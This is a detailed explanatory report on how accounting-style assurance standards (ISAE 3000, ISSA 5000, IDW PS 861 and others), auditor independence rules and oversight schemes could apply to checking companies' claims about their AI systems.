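ISSA 5000, the international standard for sustainability assurance, is the closest existing model for assurance on a company's public reports about its AI. Both kinds of report combine measurements, descriptions of procedures and promises, and companies have similar reasons to make themselves look good in them. The standard applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, or to information as at a specific date from then on. For companies that report by calendar year, it first applies to the report on 2027. Auditors may adopt it earlier, but they won't have much experience with it until 2028.

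Before ISSA 5000, auditors mostly did sustainability assurance under ISAE 3000, the general standard. FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard* cites a finding that 99% of the largest audit firms used ISAE 3000 or a national equivalent in 2021. AI assurance could likewise become common under the general standard before it gets its own.

Much of ISSA 5000 would transfer easily:

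- The auditor considers the different ways a statement could be wrong. Did the event happen, and was it this company's doing? Is anything missing? Is the measurement right, and does it belong to this period? For AI, the auditor would add a check that it belongs to this version of the model.
- Presentation counts. A company that prints its good results in large, bright type and its bad ones in small, pale type may have misstated its performance even if every number is correct.
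- The auditor reads the rest of the document for contradictions. If the safety chapter reports a serious weakness and the chief executive's letter calls the model the safest ever built, the auditor has to raise it.
- The title of the auditor's report must show whether the assurance is limited or reasonable, and different parts of the company's report can have different levels.

The biggest obstacle is finding criteria to check the report against. ISSA 5000 covers how an auditor checks a sustainability report, but not what the report should contain. For that, companies can choose from several established frameworks. No AI reporting framework is as detailed, so a developer would probably have to write many of its own definitions.

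The evidence is different too. An auditor can check a factory's reported emissions against its electricity bills and hours of operation, because emissions tend to rise and fall with both. There is no similar relationship that an auditor can use to estimate how many dangerous answers a chatbot gave. A yearly report also suits a factory better than a model that the developer replaces every few months.

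Secrecy also makes public reports harder to assure. A developer that tests whether its model can help people make biological weapons has good reason not to publish the details. The auditor would need to read the unpublished version and judge whether the public one still gives a fair picture, which could be difficult when the most alarming results are also the most dangerous to publish.

For now, an auditor of a separate AI safety report would have to use ISAE 3000 and borrow from ISSA 5000, which applies only to sustainability information. That category includes social and governance matters that the company decides to report on, so a company that discussed its AI systems in its sustainability report could apparently have those passages assured under ISSA 5000.

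### Does anyone check the Hiroshima reports?

The main international scheme for public reporting on AI is the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It is voluntary and grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Companies answer questions about how they follow the code's 11 actions, in areas such as risk assessment and incident reporting. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round in 2025 produced 25 reports. The OECD (2026) launched a shorter version in May 2026, mainly to attract smaller companies.

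The framework does not require assurance. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it answered every question, and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions." The company attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD also says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

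The OECD can remove a company from the list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. It can also ask for supporting material that isn't public. These powers may discourage outright lies, but someone has to find a reason to use them. A journalist or former employee might find one, but the OECD's own analysis of the reports is less likely to reveal one because it summarizes what companies wrote.

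A company could still hire an auditor to check the answers in its Hiroshima report under ISAE 3000. If it wrote that it tests every model before release, the auditor could compare its releases with its test records. Outsiders already review some other company reports. For example, the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report. But a company that paid for assurance would appear on the same list as one that didn't, so it would need to benefit from the expense in some other way.

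### Auditing a single sentence

Here is an invented sentence from a developer's safety report:

> Before we released the model in June, independent experts tested whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. They found no significant increase in risk, and our safeguards will keep that risk low.

It contains at least six claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence the auditor would want |
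|---|---|
| The tests took place before the release | Dated test logs and the release record |
| The experts tested the model that the public received | The version and settings in the logs, compared with those of the live service |
| The experts were independent | Contracts, payments, other work for the developer, and any right the developer had to edit their findings |
| They found no significant increase in risk | The full results, obtained directly from the experts, and the definition of "significant" |
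| The safeguards are in place | The settings of the live service, and attempts to get past them |
| The safeguards will keep the risk low | The developer's assumptions about attackers, its record with earlier models, and its plans for monitoring and updates |

The auditor could probably check the date in an afternoon, but the fourth claim would take much longer. Suppose the experts gave a harmless stand-in task to 80 novices. Eight of the 40 who had only the internet succeeded (20%), as did 13 of the 40 who also had the model (32.5%). With so few people, this difference is not statistically significant, so the developer's wording is defensible. But the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about seven percentage points to a rise of about 32, and most readers would take "no significant increase" to mean that the experts had ruled out a large one. The auditor should ask the developer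 to replace that wording with the figures.

On the last claim, the auditor could at most conclude that the developer had a reasonable basis for its prediction. A single conclusion on the whole sentence would make the prediction look as well supported as the date, so the auditor should give a separate conclusion on each.

### Why omissions are harder to detect than errors

Suppose the developer had hired three groups of experts. Two found nothing worrying. The third found that the model helped novices a great deal, and the developer left that group's work out of the report. The auditor could check the sentence above against the records of the first two groups and find every factual claim in it correct.

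An auditor can find errors by comparing the report's statements with the evidence. Omissions leave no statement to check, so the auditor has to start from the records and see whether the report covers them. For example, the auditor could list every payment to outside testers and ask what each one produced. Bills for computing time might also reveal internal tests that the report doesn't mention.

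ISSA 5000 gives the example of a mining company that describes how it is restoring the land at three of its sites but omits two others that are seriously damaged and that it has no plans to restore. An auditor has a good chance of catching this, because a mine is hard to hide and the company probably needed a permit for it. But a test run by an AI developer may leave only a few files on the developer's servers. If an employee ran the test on spare computers and deleted the results, the auditor might never find out.

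Every report leaves almost everything out, so the auditor also needs grounds for calling the missing information an omission, and these normally come from the criteria. If the criteria require the developer to report all tests for biological risks, leaving out the third group is clearly a misstatement, but if they only require it to "describe its testing", the developer can argue that it did. Some reporting frameworks also require a fair picture overall, which can mean disclosing more than the listed items. Under a framework without that requirement, ISSA 5000 doesn't require auditors to assess whether the picture is fair, but they must still raise the matter with management if they conclude that the report is misleading.

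A test that the developer never ran is even harder to detect, since there is no result to find. The auditor can notice the gap only by comparing the developer's work with a list of what the developer should have tested. Developers could help by giving the auditor a list of planned tests before running any of them. The auditor could then ask about any that are missing from the report.

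## Who may act as the auditor, and who checks the auditor?

An auditor must be competent enough to see why a missing test result matters and independent enough to report it. Most of the rules on competence and independence come from accountancy, in IESBA's ethics code (the Code) and the IAASB's standards, but neither board licenses anyone to audit AI.

### Independence and the threats to it

The Code (IESBA, 2025) requires an auditor to have both independence of mind and independence in appearance. Independence of mind means being able to reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the auditor's integrity, objectivity or skepticism. An auditor who owns shares in an AI developer might judge its model fairly, but readers cannot know that,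 so the shares still compromise independence in appearance.

The outsider doesn't have to be an accountant but must know enough to weigh the facts. For AI, this leaves room for disagreement. People who work in machine learning may see nothing odd about a tester receiving free computing credits from the developer, while a member of the public might see a conflict of interest.

The Code names five threats to independence:

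| Threat | What could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the auditor | One chatbot developer provides a quarter of the audit firm's income |
| Self-review | The auditor has to judge the firm's own earlier work | The firm's consultants designed the lender's bias tests last year |
| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's position | The auditor speaks for the developer at a hearing on AI regulation |
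| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too accepting | The lead tester spent years on the developer's safety team |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure stops the auditor from acting objectively | The developer hints that it will sue over a critical report |

One circumstance can create several threats. For example, an accountancy firm that runs its own software on a developer's model benefits from a good relationship with the developer and might fear losing access to the model after a harsh report. When a threat is too great, the auditor has to remove its cause, reduce it with safeguards, or decline the work. An auditor can sell shares, and a firm can take the former safety employee off the team. But if the firm's consultants designed the tests behind the lender's claim, the firm should probably decline, because even if another colleague reviewed the work,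 the firm would still be checking itself.

The ownership of audit firms is a newer concern. PIOB (2026), the board that oversees IESBA, reports that private equity investment in these firms has been increasing. A fund could own part of both an AI company and its auditor. In June, IESBA (2026) approved a project to gather information on the ethical problems this creates.

### The lighter rules for AI engagements

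Part 4B of IESBA's Code sets the independence rules for assurance other than audits and reviews of financial statements. *Alignment of Part 4B of the Code to ISAE 3000 (Revised)* describes how the board brought the terms in Part 4B into line with that standard, so an accountant who gives assurance on an AI system normally works under both. Part 4B covers fees, gifts, lawsuits, shareholdings, loans, family and business relationships, previous jobs with the client, and other services the firm sells to the client.

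In New Zealand's version, published by XRB, a firm is "independent" if it has complied with these provisions. A firm that calls itself independent in a report on an AI system is therefore claiming to have followed the rules, and may still have ties to the client.

The rules in Part 4B are looser than those for financial audits in Part 4A. In a staff guide to the Code, IESBA (2026) explains that the public interest in other assurance work is typically lower. Part 4A bans auditors from selling certain services to their clients, whereas Part 4B mostly leaves the auditor to weigh the threat such services pose. Part 4A also requires the other firms in the auditor's network to be independent of the client. If the German member of an international network built a lender's credit model and the British member gives assurance on it, Part 4B sets no independence requirements for the German firm, although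 the British firm would still have to consider any threat to its own judgement.

IESBA's reason for the lighter rules is doubtful for AI, because more people may depend on a popular chatbot than on the accounts of most listed companies. The Code already makes an exception for assurance of most public sustainability reports, applying independence rules equivalent to those for audits. A firm could therefore face stricter independence rules when it checks a developer's published emissions than when it checks the developer's claim that its model won't help anyone build a biological weapon.

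The Code warns financial auditors about earning a large proportion of a client's fees from services other than the audit. If a developer's financial auditor also provides assurance over its AI systems, the fees for that work would count as fees for other services. PIOB has criticized this treatment of assurance work as inconsistent and needlessly complex, but the rule might encourage developers to hire a different firm for the AI work.

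IESBA recently asked national standard-setters about Part 4B, but only about its use for sustainability engagements. Its questionnaire asked which of these engagements would stay under Part 4B, who uses the reports, which assurance and ethics standards apply, whether non-accountants do the work, and whether the rules have gaps. New Zealand's reply, in a board pack from NZAuASB (2026), mentions checks on green bonds and on loans whose interest rate depends on sustainability targets. It reports no complaints about Part 4B. In June 2026, IESBA decided not to start a project, citing limited information and no perceived gaps. Because the questionnaire did not cover AI, this decision is not evidence that Part 4B suits assurance over AI systems.

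### Can someone outside accountancy be the auditor?

Auditors from outside accountancy can use ISAE 3000, but they must follow ethics rules equivalent to those for accountants and work in a firm that manages quality as strictly as an accountancy firm must. The person in charge of the engagement must have extensive training in assurance and know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. Machine-learning laboratories may struggle to find someone with the assurance training, and accountancy firms may struggle to find someone who knows enough about AI.

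According to the PIOB, only professional accountants must follow Part 4B, and others are encouraged to. A testing company therefore takes on equivalent obligations only if it claims to follow ISAE 3000.

It can be unclear who decides whether other ethics rules are at least as demanding as the IESBA Code. For sustainability work under ISSA 5000, the *Joint IAASB IESBA FAQs on Sustainability Assurance* (2025) explain that an "appropriate authority" must decide. ISAE 3000 has no such condition, so a testing company could compare its own ethics policy with the Code and declare it equivalent. A reader would do well to ask for that comparison.

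### Relying on machine-learning experts

Whether a machine-learning specialist who helps the auditor must be independent depends on the job. Applied to AI, the guidance in IESBA's *Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025) leads to these results:

| What the specialist does | Status | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the lender's stored applications under the auditor's direction | Member of the team | Independence |
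| Advises on a disputed finding under the firm's consultation procedure | Member of the team | Independence |
| Carries out a separate technical analysis, which the auditor then evaluates | External expert, unless employed by the firm | The auditor assesses competence, capabilities and objectivity |
| Tests the model for the developer, which uses the results in its report | Management's expert | The auditor treats the results as information from the developer |

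Developers often describe outside testers as independent, but for the auditor, results that the developer commissioned for its own report are the developer's evidence.

An auditor who uses an external expert must get written answers about the expert's interests and relationships. For an AI engagement, the Code lists three matters to ask about, and the auditor should consider whether to ask for more. For an audit of a listed company's accounts, the list has 15 items. The auditor doesn't have to verify the answers but must follow up any doubts. The client may pay the expert's bill, but the auditor should then consider whether this gives the client influence.

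An expert's competence is harder to judge in a new field. IESBA acknowledges that such a field may have no professional bodies, no standards for the expert's work and no public recognition of who is good at it. The auditor also needs to be able to understand and explain the expert's results. IESBA lists the inability to do so as a self-interest threat, presumably because an auditor who wants to finish the job has a reason to accept whatever the expert concludes.

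In January 2026, the IAASB added a paragraph to ISAE 3000 that forbids auditors from using an expert's work if they conclude that the expert lacks the necessary competence, capabilities or objectivity. Auditors already had to evaluate these qualities, and the ban had been implicit. Some commenters on the draft worried about countries with few experts. The IAASB replied that safeguards can still reduce a threat to objectivity. It did not require written answers from experts, because not every ethics code requires them.

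The ban applies to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, while IESBA's new rules on experts apply to reporting periods that begin on or after that date. An engagement that starts in January 2027 and covers a company's figures for 2026 would therefore fall under the ban but not the rule on written answers.

The ban could cause difficulties for AI engagements because many of the people best able to test an advanced model have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to work there. IESBA suggests safeguards such as giving the affected part of the work to another expert or having another qualified person evaluate it. These help only if a second expert without the same ties is available.

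### How a firm manages quality

Individual auditors can do poor work because of a tight deadline or a bad manager, so the IAASB also has a standard for firms, ISQM 1. A firm must set objectives for the quality of its work, identify what could stop it from meeting them, and design responses. The objectives cover leadership, ethics, the choice of clients, the way teams work, and resources such as staff and software. The firm must also inspect some completed engagements and, at least once a year, evaluate its whole system of quality management.

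A firm that moves into AI assurance might identify a risk that partners will sign conclusions based on tests they don't understand. It could require them to consult a specialist outside the team and record how they dealt with the advice. When it inspects finished work, it could have someone rerun a sample of the tests instead of only reading the file.

ISQM 1 also applies to the firm's own tools, including any AI model it uses to grade another model's answers. Suppliers typically limit what they reveal about how they developed their tools, according to the IAASB's catalogue of technology issues, which the New Zealand pack reproduces. Smaller firms have the most trouble because they buy more of their software. Since June 2025, the IAASB has been studying how firms apply ISQM 1 to such technology.

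The weakness of ISQM 1 is that it relies mostly on firms to check themselves. The PIOB cites "persistent cases of unethical behavior within firms" as a reason for IESBA's separate project on firm culture and governance. In June 2026, IESBA agreed to add one broad requirement on firm culture and governance to the Code, with voluntary guidance on how to apply it.

### Are auditors lenient towards the companies that pay them?

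An auditor can follow all these rules and still want to keep the client. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one, so auditors may profit from a reputation for leniency. Readers could weaken that incentive by giving little weight to clean reports from lenient auditors, but with AI they rarely see enough of the evidence to tell which auditors are lenient.

The best test of the objection comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been hiring certified auditors to measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomized experiment on 473 plants. They left 240 under the normal system and changed four things for the other 233:

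- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that plants in the control group paid on average.
- Independent engineers went back without warning to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

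Under the normal system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The changes cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the result doesn't depend on having picked better auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

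Gujarat already had several of the safeguards people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants often paid less than a proper audit cost, which suggests some auditors skipped some of the measurements.

These numbers are not an estimate of how often AI auditors mislead people. Regulators, auditors and plant operators in Gujarat agreed before the experiment that the audits were unreliable. An international accountancy firm probably has more to lose from a scandal than those auditors did, and a company that buys assurance voluntarily may want a report that customers will believe. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

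There is some evidence of the same problem in credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

The problem carries over to AI assurance more easily than the remedy does. An engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same chimney ten days later. A second team can rerun a test on an AI model if the developer has kept that version, but can't so easily check a judgement about whether the criteria were suitable or an omission was material. If pay depended on accuracy, auditors might concentrate on whatever was easiest to check. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. Few AI assurance reports are backed by comparable powers, so even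 honest ones might not change what developers do.

### Comparing the remedies

Duflo and colleagues tested their changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If the plant still chooses its auditor, for instance, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to the auditor even when some measurements are repeated.

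Random assignment stops a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it could send a specialist in hiring software to test a model for biological risks, or give a developer's secrets to a firm that works closely with the developer's rival. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. If only four firms can test an advanced AI model and two of them have conflicts of interest, choosing randomly between the other two achieves little. Auditors also lose the chance to win clients by doing better work, so someone else has to check the quality of their audits.

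Under a pooled-fee system, companies pay into a fund that pays the auditors. Someone has to set the fee, and if it is too low, auditors will skip tests. The Gujarat experiment could use a flat fee because most of the plants were textile factories, but checking a small hiring tool costs far less than checking a frontier developer's model. The researchers also raised the money for the fund themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether companies would accept a levy. If companies can still pick their auditors, pooling does little to stop them from picking lenient ones.

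Rotation has a weaker record. Under the Code, key partners on audits of listed companies, banks and insurers must step down after seven years. This limits how familiar they become with the client, but the firm keeps the fee, so its financial interest is unchanged. Replacing the whole firm would address that, but would also lose what the firm has learned about the developer's systems. Gujarat's three-year limit on firms did not prevent false reports. Seven years is also a very long time for AI, since a partner could sign reports on dozens of model versions before having to step down.

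After rotating off, the lead partner must stay away from the audit for five years, the quality reviewer for three and other key partners for two. A similar cooling-off period could stop AI testers from auditing a developer they have just left, or from joining one they have just audited. The loss of expertise would be serious in such a small field, because someone who recently worked at a developer may be the most likely to notice a missing test. A shorter ban covering only the products the tester worked on would exclude fewer experts, but auditors would still want to keep paying clients under any cooling-off period.

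Accreditation could exclude people who don't know how to test an AI system, much as national bodies already accredit ISO certifiers. However, Gujarat required its environmental auditors to have degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and qualified auditors still filed false reports. Nobody has agreed on what an AI auditor's exam should contain, and an early version might protect established firms and outdated methods. Accreditation would be more useful if the accreditor regularly checked auditors' work and removed those who misreported.

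A public inspectorate could check the auditors. In the United States, a 2002 law put the auditors of listed companies under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit those companies, investigates failures and imposes fines. Its inspections don't cover AI assurance. The EU's Digital Services Act has independence rules for auditors of large online platforms, but most AI engagements fall outside it.

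An inspectorate for AI auditors would need to repeat some tests as well as read files. Suppose a lenient report lets an auditor keep a client worth $100,000 in profit, and inspectors repeat 20% of engagements, as in Gujarat. If they always detect leniency in the engagements they repeat, the auditor must lose more than $500,000 when caught for leniency to be unprofitable on average. If they repeat only 2%, the loss must exceed $5 million.

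Inspection is expensive, and a public body would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Inspection would also give more people access to dangerous test results. Cautious auditors might work to satisfy the inspector's checklist. Inspectors can also miss problems, as New York's department apparently did when it reviewed published bias audits.

For legally required audits, the most promising combination is probably a random choice among qualified firms, a fee that covers the full cost of testing, and unannounced repeat tests. A government can't easily impose this on voluntary engagements, because companies could stop buying assurance. A large customer, such as a bank that wants to use a credit model, could instead choose and pay the auditor itself and make the auditor's access to the model a condition of the purchase. Smaller customers would have to share the cost, and each would have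 a reason to wait for the others to pay.

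## How do national assurance standards compare for AI?

Most countries have no assurance standard for AI. Their auditors apply ISAE 3000 or a similar standard, and have to find suitable criteria for each engagement. Germany is the main exception. In March 2023 its Institute of Public Auditors (IDW), the profession's private standard-setter, issued PS 861, an auditing standard for AI systems that includes its own criteria.

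### Germany's PS 861

Betriebs-Berater (2023), a German law and business journal, explains why IDW wrote the standard. AI systems tend to be one of a kind, because their behavior depends on how people build, train and use them, and companies that rely on them need some way to judge whether they are reliable. PS 861 builds on ISAE 3000 and doesn't replace it. According to Rödl & Partner's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* (2024), auditors base their PS 861 reports on the international standard, and they examine a description of the AI system that the company's management has written. (Rödl & Partner sells AI audits, as do several of the other German firms mentioned here.)

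IDW's 2022 draft standard defined AI narrowly. According to Jakoby's *Audits of artificial intelligence (AI) systems*, it left out classical statistics and programmed routines such as robotic process automation, in which software repeats fixed steps that an office worker would otherwise carry out. The definition therefore depends on the technique a system uses rather than on how its decisions affect people. Many lenders score applicants with logistic regression, a classical statistical method that would be out of scope on a strict reading, even though such a model can refuse just as many people as a neural network. An auditor could still examine the model under ISAE 3000, but without the draft's ready-made criteria.

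Rödl & Partner's *AI in Business* (2025) lists the five components of an AI system under PS 861. For the lender in the earlier example, they would mean roughly this:

- Governance, compliance and monitoring: the lender has made someone responsible for the credit model, has a way to find and fix weaknesses, and makes clear when a person must step in.
- Data: the lender knows where the data came from, whether it suits the purpose, and what has changed since.
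- Algorithms and models: the model is accurate enough for lending, staff can trace its decisions, and someone tests and approves any manual change to its training.
- Application: only approved versions go live, and the lender monitors how the system runs.
- IT infrastructure: the lender controls access to the system and has working backups.

The list is broad enough that a PS 861 auditor would have had two reasons to look for the lender's 220 unreviewed refusals, because the failure concerned both human oversight and the backup system. The third component would be harder to assess, since the lender bought its model and the supplier holds most of the evidence.

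The auditor judges these components against four criteria, which PKF Fasselt, another audit firm, describes on its website. The first is ethical and legal compliance, which means the company uses AI in line with the law and its own "ethically indispensable values". The second is traceability, which means the company documents the data and steps behind a decision and can explain them to the user. The third is IT security. The fourth is performance, which means the system can meet the requirements the company has set for it.

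The company therefore sets part of the test itself. Suppose one lender requires its model to be at least 75% accurate, on the measure used earlier, and another requires only 60%, where random scores would achieve about 50%. Both models could meet the performance criterion, so two clean PS 861 reports don't show that the models are equally good. ISAE 3000's rules on suitable criteria still apply, so the auditor should ask whether a requirement as low as 60% would mislead readers. Of the four criteria, the legal requirements and IT security depend least on the company's own choices.

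Under PS 861, a company can order a design engagement or an effectiveness engagement. In a design engagement, the auditor concludes whether the company's measures are adequate and whether they exist on a particular date. In an effectiveness engagement, the auditor also concludes whether they worked over a period. Suppose a company updates its hiring tool 24 times in a year and requires a manager to approve every update. An auditor doing a design engagement might read the rule, see that the approval system is running, and find nothing wrong. An auditor doing an effectiveness engagement would go through the year's updates and might find that three went live without approval. Both engagements aim for reasonable assurance, so a reader can't distinguish them by the level of assurance alone.

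### Is anyone using it?

IDW does not seem to have revised PS 861. WPK, the chamber to which German auditors must belong, still lists the standard in its *Fragen und Antworten zum Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz in der WP-Praxis* (May 2026) and mentions no newer version. IDW instead published questions and answers in June 2025 on using PS 861 to test whether a system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. This test fits under the legal criterion. The resulting PS 861 report is separate from the conformity assessments that the Act itself requires.

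German auditors disagree about where PS 861 applies. In a magazine published by the market research firm Lünendonk (2026), the accountancy firm EY describes the standard as suitable both within the annual audit of a company's accounts and in a special audit. WPK, the auditors' chamber, describes it as a standard for voluntary audits outside the audit of accounts. WPK is the better authority, and PSP (2023), a Munich firm that reported on the final text when it came out, describes the scope the same way. Three auditors from a different firm say in the Lünendonk magazine that no auditing standard yet deals with the effect of AI on company accounts, so they rely on general IT rules. A clean audit of a company's accounts therefore does not show that anyone has examined its AI under PS 861.

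There is little public evidence that companies buy these audits. Several firms offer them, and E3 Magazine reports that KPMG follows PS 861 and ISO/IEC 42001 in its AI audits, but no firm gives how many engagements it has done. Demand may be low. The three auditors in the Lünendonk magazine say that complex AI is still rare in their clients' finance departments, partly because companies don't trust it to keep the books unsupervised. Their comments are weaker evidence for hiring or customer service, where companies may be quicker to adopt it.

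PS 861 also competes with criteria for AI cloud services that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published in February 2021. BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) sets a baseline level of security for services that use standard machine-learning methods and improve by training on data. The criteria cover everything from development and testing to monitoring in use, and BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* says the audit report should help users assess whether a service suits them. AIC4 extends C5, BSI's older cloud security catalogue, and according to KPMG, a provider needs a valid C5 report before it can have an AIC4 audit.

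At least one large AI provider, Salesforce, has an ISAE 3000 report against C5, the older catalogue. Salesforce's *C5 (ISAE 3000) Report* (2026) covers the Einstein Platform and Agentforce, two of its AI products, from May 2025 to May 2026. It is available to customers, who have to accept a confidentiality statement to open it. Because C5 is about cloud security, customers can learn from such a report how Salesforce protects its systems, but should not expect to learn how often its AI agents give wrong answers.

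### General standards in other countries

The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands all have general standards that an auditor can apply to AI. The British and Australian standards are so close to the international standard, ISAE 3000, that an auditor who complies with either also complies with ISAE 3000. The most important differences are in who may do the work and who does the measuring.

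In Australia, AUASB's *Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2022) replaces the international term "practitioner" with "assurance practitioner" to explicitly include people from outside accountancy. In the United States, state laws generally reserve work under the attestation standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) for licensed accountancy firms, so a machine-learning laboratory can help with such an engagement but can't sign the report.

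NOREA, the Dutch association of IT auditors, has its own version of ISAE 3000, called Directive 3000, and in 2021 it published guiding principles for investigating AI. Its members specialize in examining computer systems, so they may need less retraining for AI than accountants would, though they would still have to learn how to test a model whose answers vary.

The UK's changes mostly concern independence. Lumsdon-Taylor (2025), in *Don't dismiss ISAE 3000*, explains that the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator, applies its stricter ethical standard only to "public interest" assurance engagements that it has specified. The FRC thinks auditors should be as independent in those engagements as when they audit accounts. It could therefore tighten the rules for audits of a widely used chatbot by adding those audits to the engagements it has specified, without writing a new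 assurance standard.

Canada has done the most to separate attestation engagements from direct engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring. CSAE 3000 covers attestation engagements, and CSAE 3001 covers direct ones. The federal Auditor General uses CSAE 3001 for performance audits of government departments. The Dutch and the AICPA also have separate rules for direct engagements. Auditors in these countries therefore don't have to adapt the attestation rules when they measure an AI system themselves.

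US standards restrict limited assurance more than British ones do. An American accountant can provide it in an engagement called a "review", but the AICPA doesn't allow reviews of internal controls or of compliance with laws. If a developer wanted limited assurance on the controls around its model, a British auditor could provide it under ISAE (UK) 3000. An American auditor would have to do a full examination or carry out agreed-upon procedures.

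SOC 2, the American report most familiar to software buyers, is one of these full examinations. It always covers security and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which means that processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized. Of these categories, processing integrity comes closest to covering the quality of an AI system. For the lender's supplier, it might show that the right version of the model scored every application, but it would not normally show whether people with bad scores were less likely to repay.

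The table compares the standards as they apply to AI:

| Jurisdiction | Standard | Specific to AI? | Who may use it | Levels | Is the report public? | Does a law require it for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | IDW PS 861 | Yes | German public auditors | Reasonable | Not normally | No, it is voluntary |
| United States | AICPA attestation standards, including SOC 2 | No | Licensed accountancy firms | Both, but SOC 2 gives only reasonable | SOC 2 is for restricted readers; a shorter SOC 3 report can be public | No federal law; New York City requires bias audits but not under these standards |
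| United Kingdom | ISAE (UK) 3000 | No | Accountants, and others under equivalent rules | Both | The parties decide | No general requirement |
| Canada | CSAE 3000 and CSAE 3001 | No | Mainly accountants and public-sector auditors | Both | The parties decide; the Auditor General publishes its audits | No general requirement; federal peer reviews are separate |
| Australia | ASAE 3000 | No | Any competent professional under equivalent rules | Both | The parties decide | No general requirement |
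| Netherlands | NOREA Directive 3000 | No, but NOREA has AI guidance | Registered IT auditors | Both | The parties decide | No general requirement |

The last two columns probably matter more in practice than the others. A company that doesn't have to buy assurance can choose a scope that makes its system look good, and if it doesn't have to publish the report, it can withhold a bad one. A bank can demand to see the report before it buys a credit model, but people denied credit because of the model don't have the bargaining power to do the same.

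Public auditors can review AI systems that the government uses. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The public bodies could not choose a more lenient auditor, and the court published the results.

### Government programmes

Some governments are trying to build a market for AI assurance before they regulate it. In September 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance. The department considered accrediting assurance firms but thought it was too early because the technical standards were immature, so it decided to start with the people who do the work. Professional and standards bodies would draft a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and guidance on the information that auditors need from developers.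 The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

This order makes sense, because an accreditor needs something to check firms against. Lam and colleagues note that aspiring algorithm auditors have few training resources, so the skills framework would meet a need. The guidance on information will probably be less effective, because it is voluntary and a developer that doesn't want to show an auditor its logs can ignore it. An auditor's training helps little without those logs.

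Singapore began with testing. In February 2025 a government agency and the AI Verify Foundation, which the agency set up, launched a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants rarely had suitable test data at the start and often had to create it for the particular use. They found it helpful to test the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. Many used one AI model to grade another, but people had to check the grades. Singapore followed the pilot with a permanent "sandbox", where companies can try such testing, including on AI agents.

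The pilot produced technical tests, not assurance conclusions, but it gave testing firms practice on real systems. Few other programmes have done that.

Malta went further than either country in setting rules for auditors. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a voluntary certification scheme in which the country's technology regulator approves independent "systems auditors", who work under ISAE 3000. Each auditor needs a team with expertise in IT audit, cybersecurity and AI. The first audit gives assurance that the system functions correctly. Later audits use data from live operation to check that the earlier assurances still hold. The regulator used ISAE 3000 unchanged and added its own rules about who could be an auditor and what auditors had to examine.

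### Does AI need its own international standard?

No international standard for AI assurance is in development, but in March 2026 the IAASB added a wider study of other subject-specific engagements to its work plan. The study is meant to establish how close such engagements are to general-purpose external reporting, which determines whether they fall within the board's remit. The information gathering is due in 2026, and the board hasn't decided what will follow.

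If the IAASB applies this test strictly, AI assurance may only partly qualify. A frontier developer's public annual safety report looks much like general-purpose reporting, unlike a confidential report to one bank about one credit model. This split would be awkward, because the auditor might run the same tests in both cases.

The IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* announces five new topics in the third edition of the board's list of technology issues, including crypto-assets, cybersecurity threats and "potential new or evolving assurance engagements". AI assurance could fit under the last of these. The IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* describes the catalogue as a repository that helps the board set priorities, so listing a topic does not commit the board to act on it, and the possible actions include just gathering more information. The AI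 guidance that the IAASB is currently writing, a series of four guides due for completion in mid-2027, covers the AI tools that auditors use themselves.

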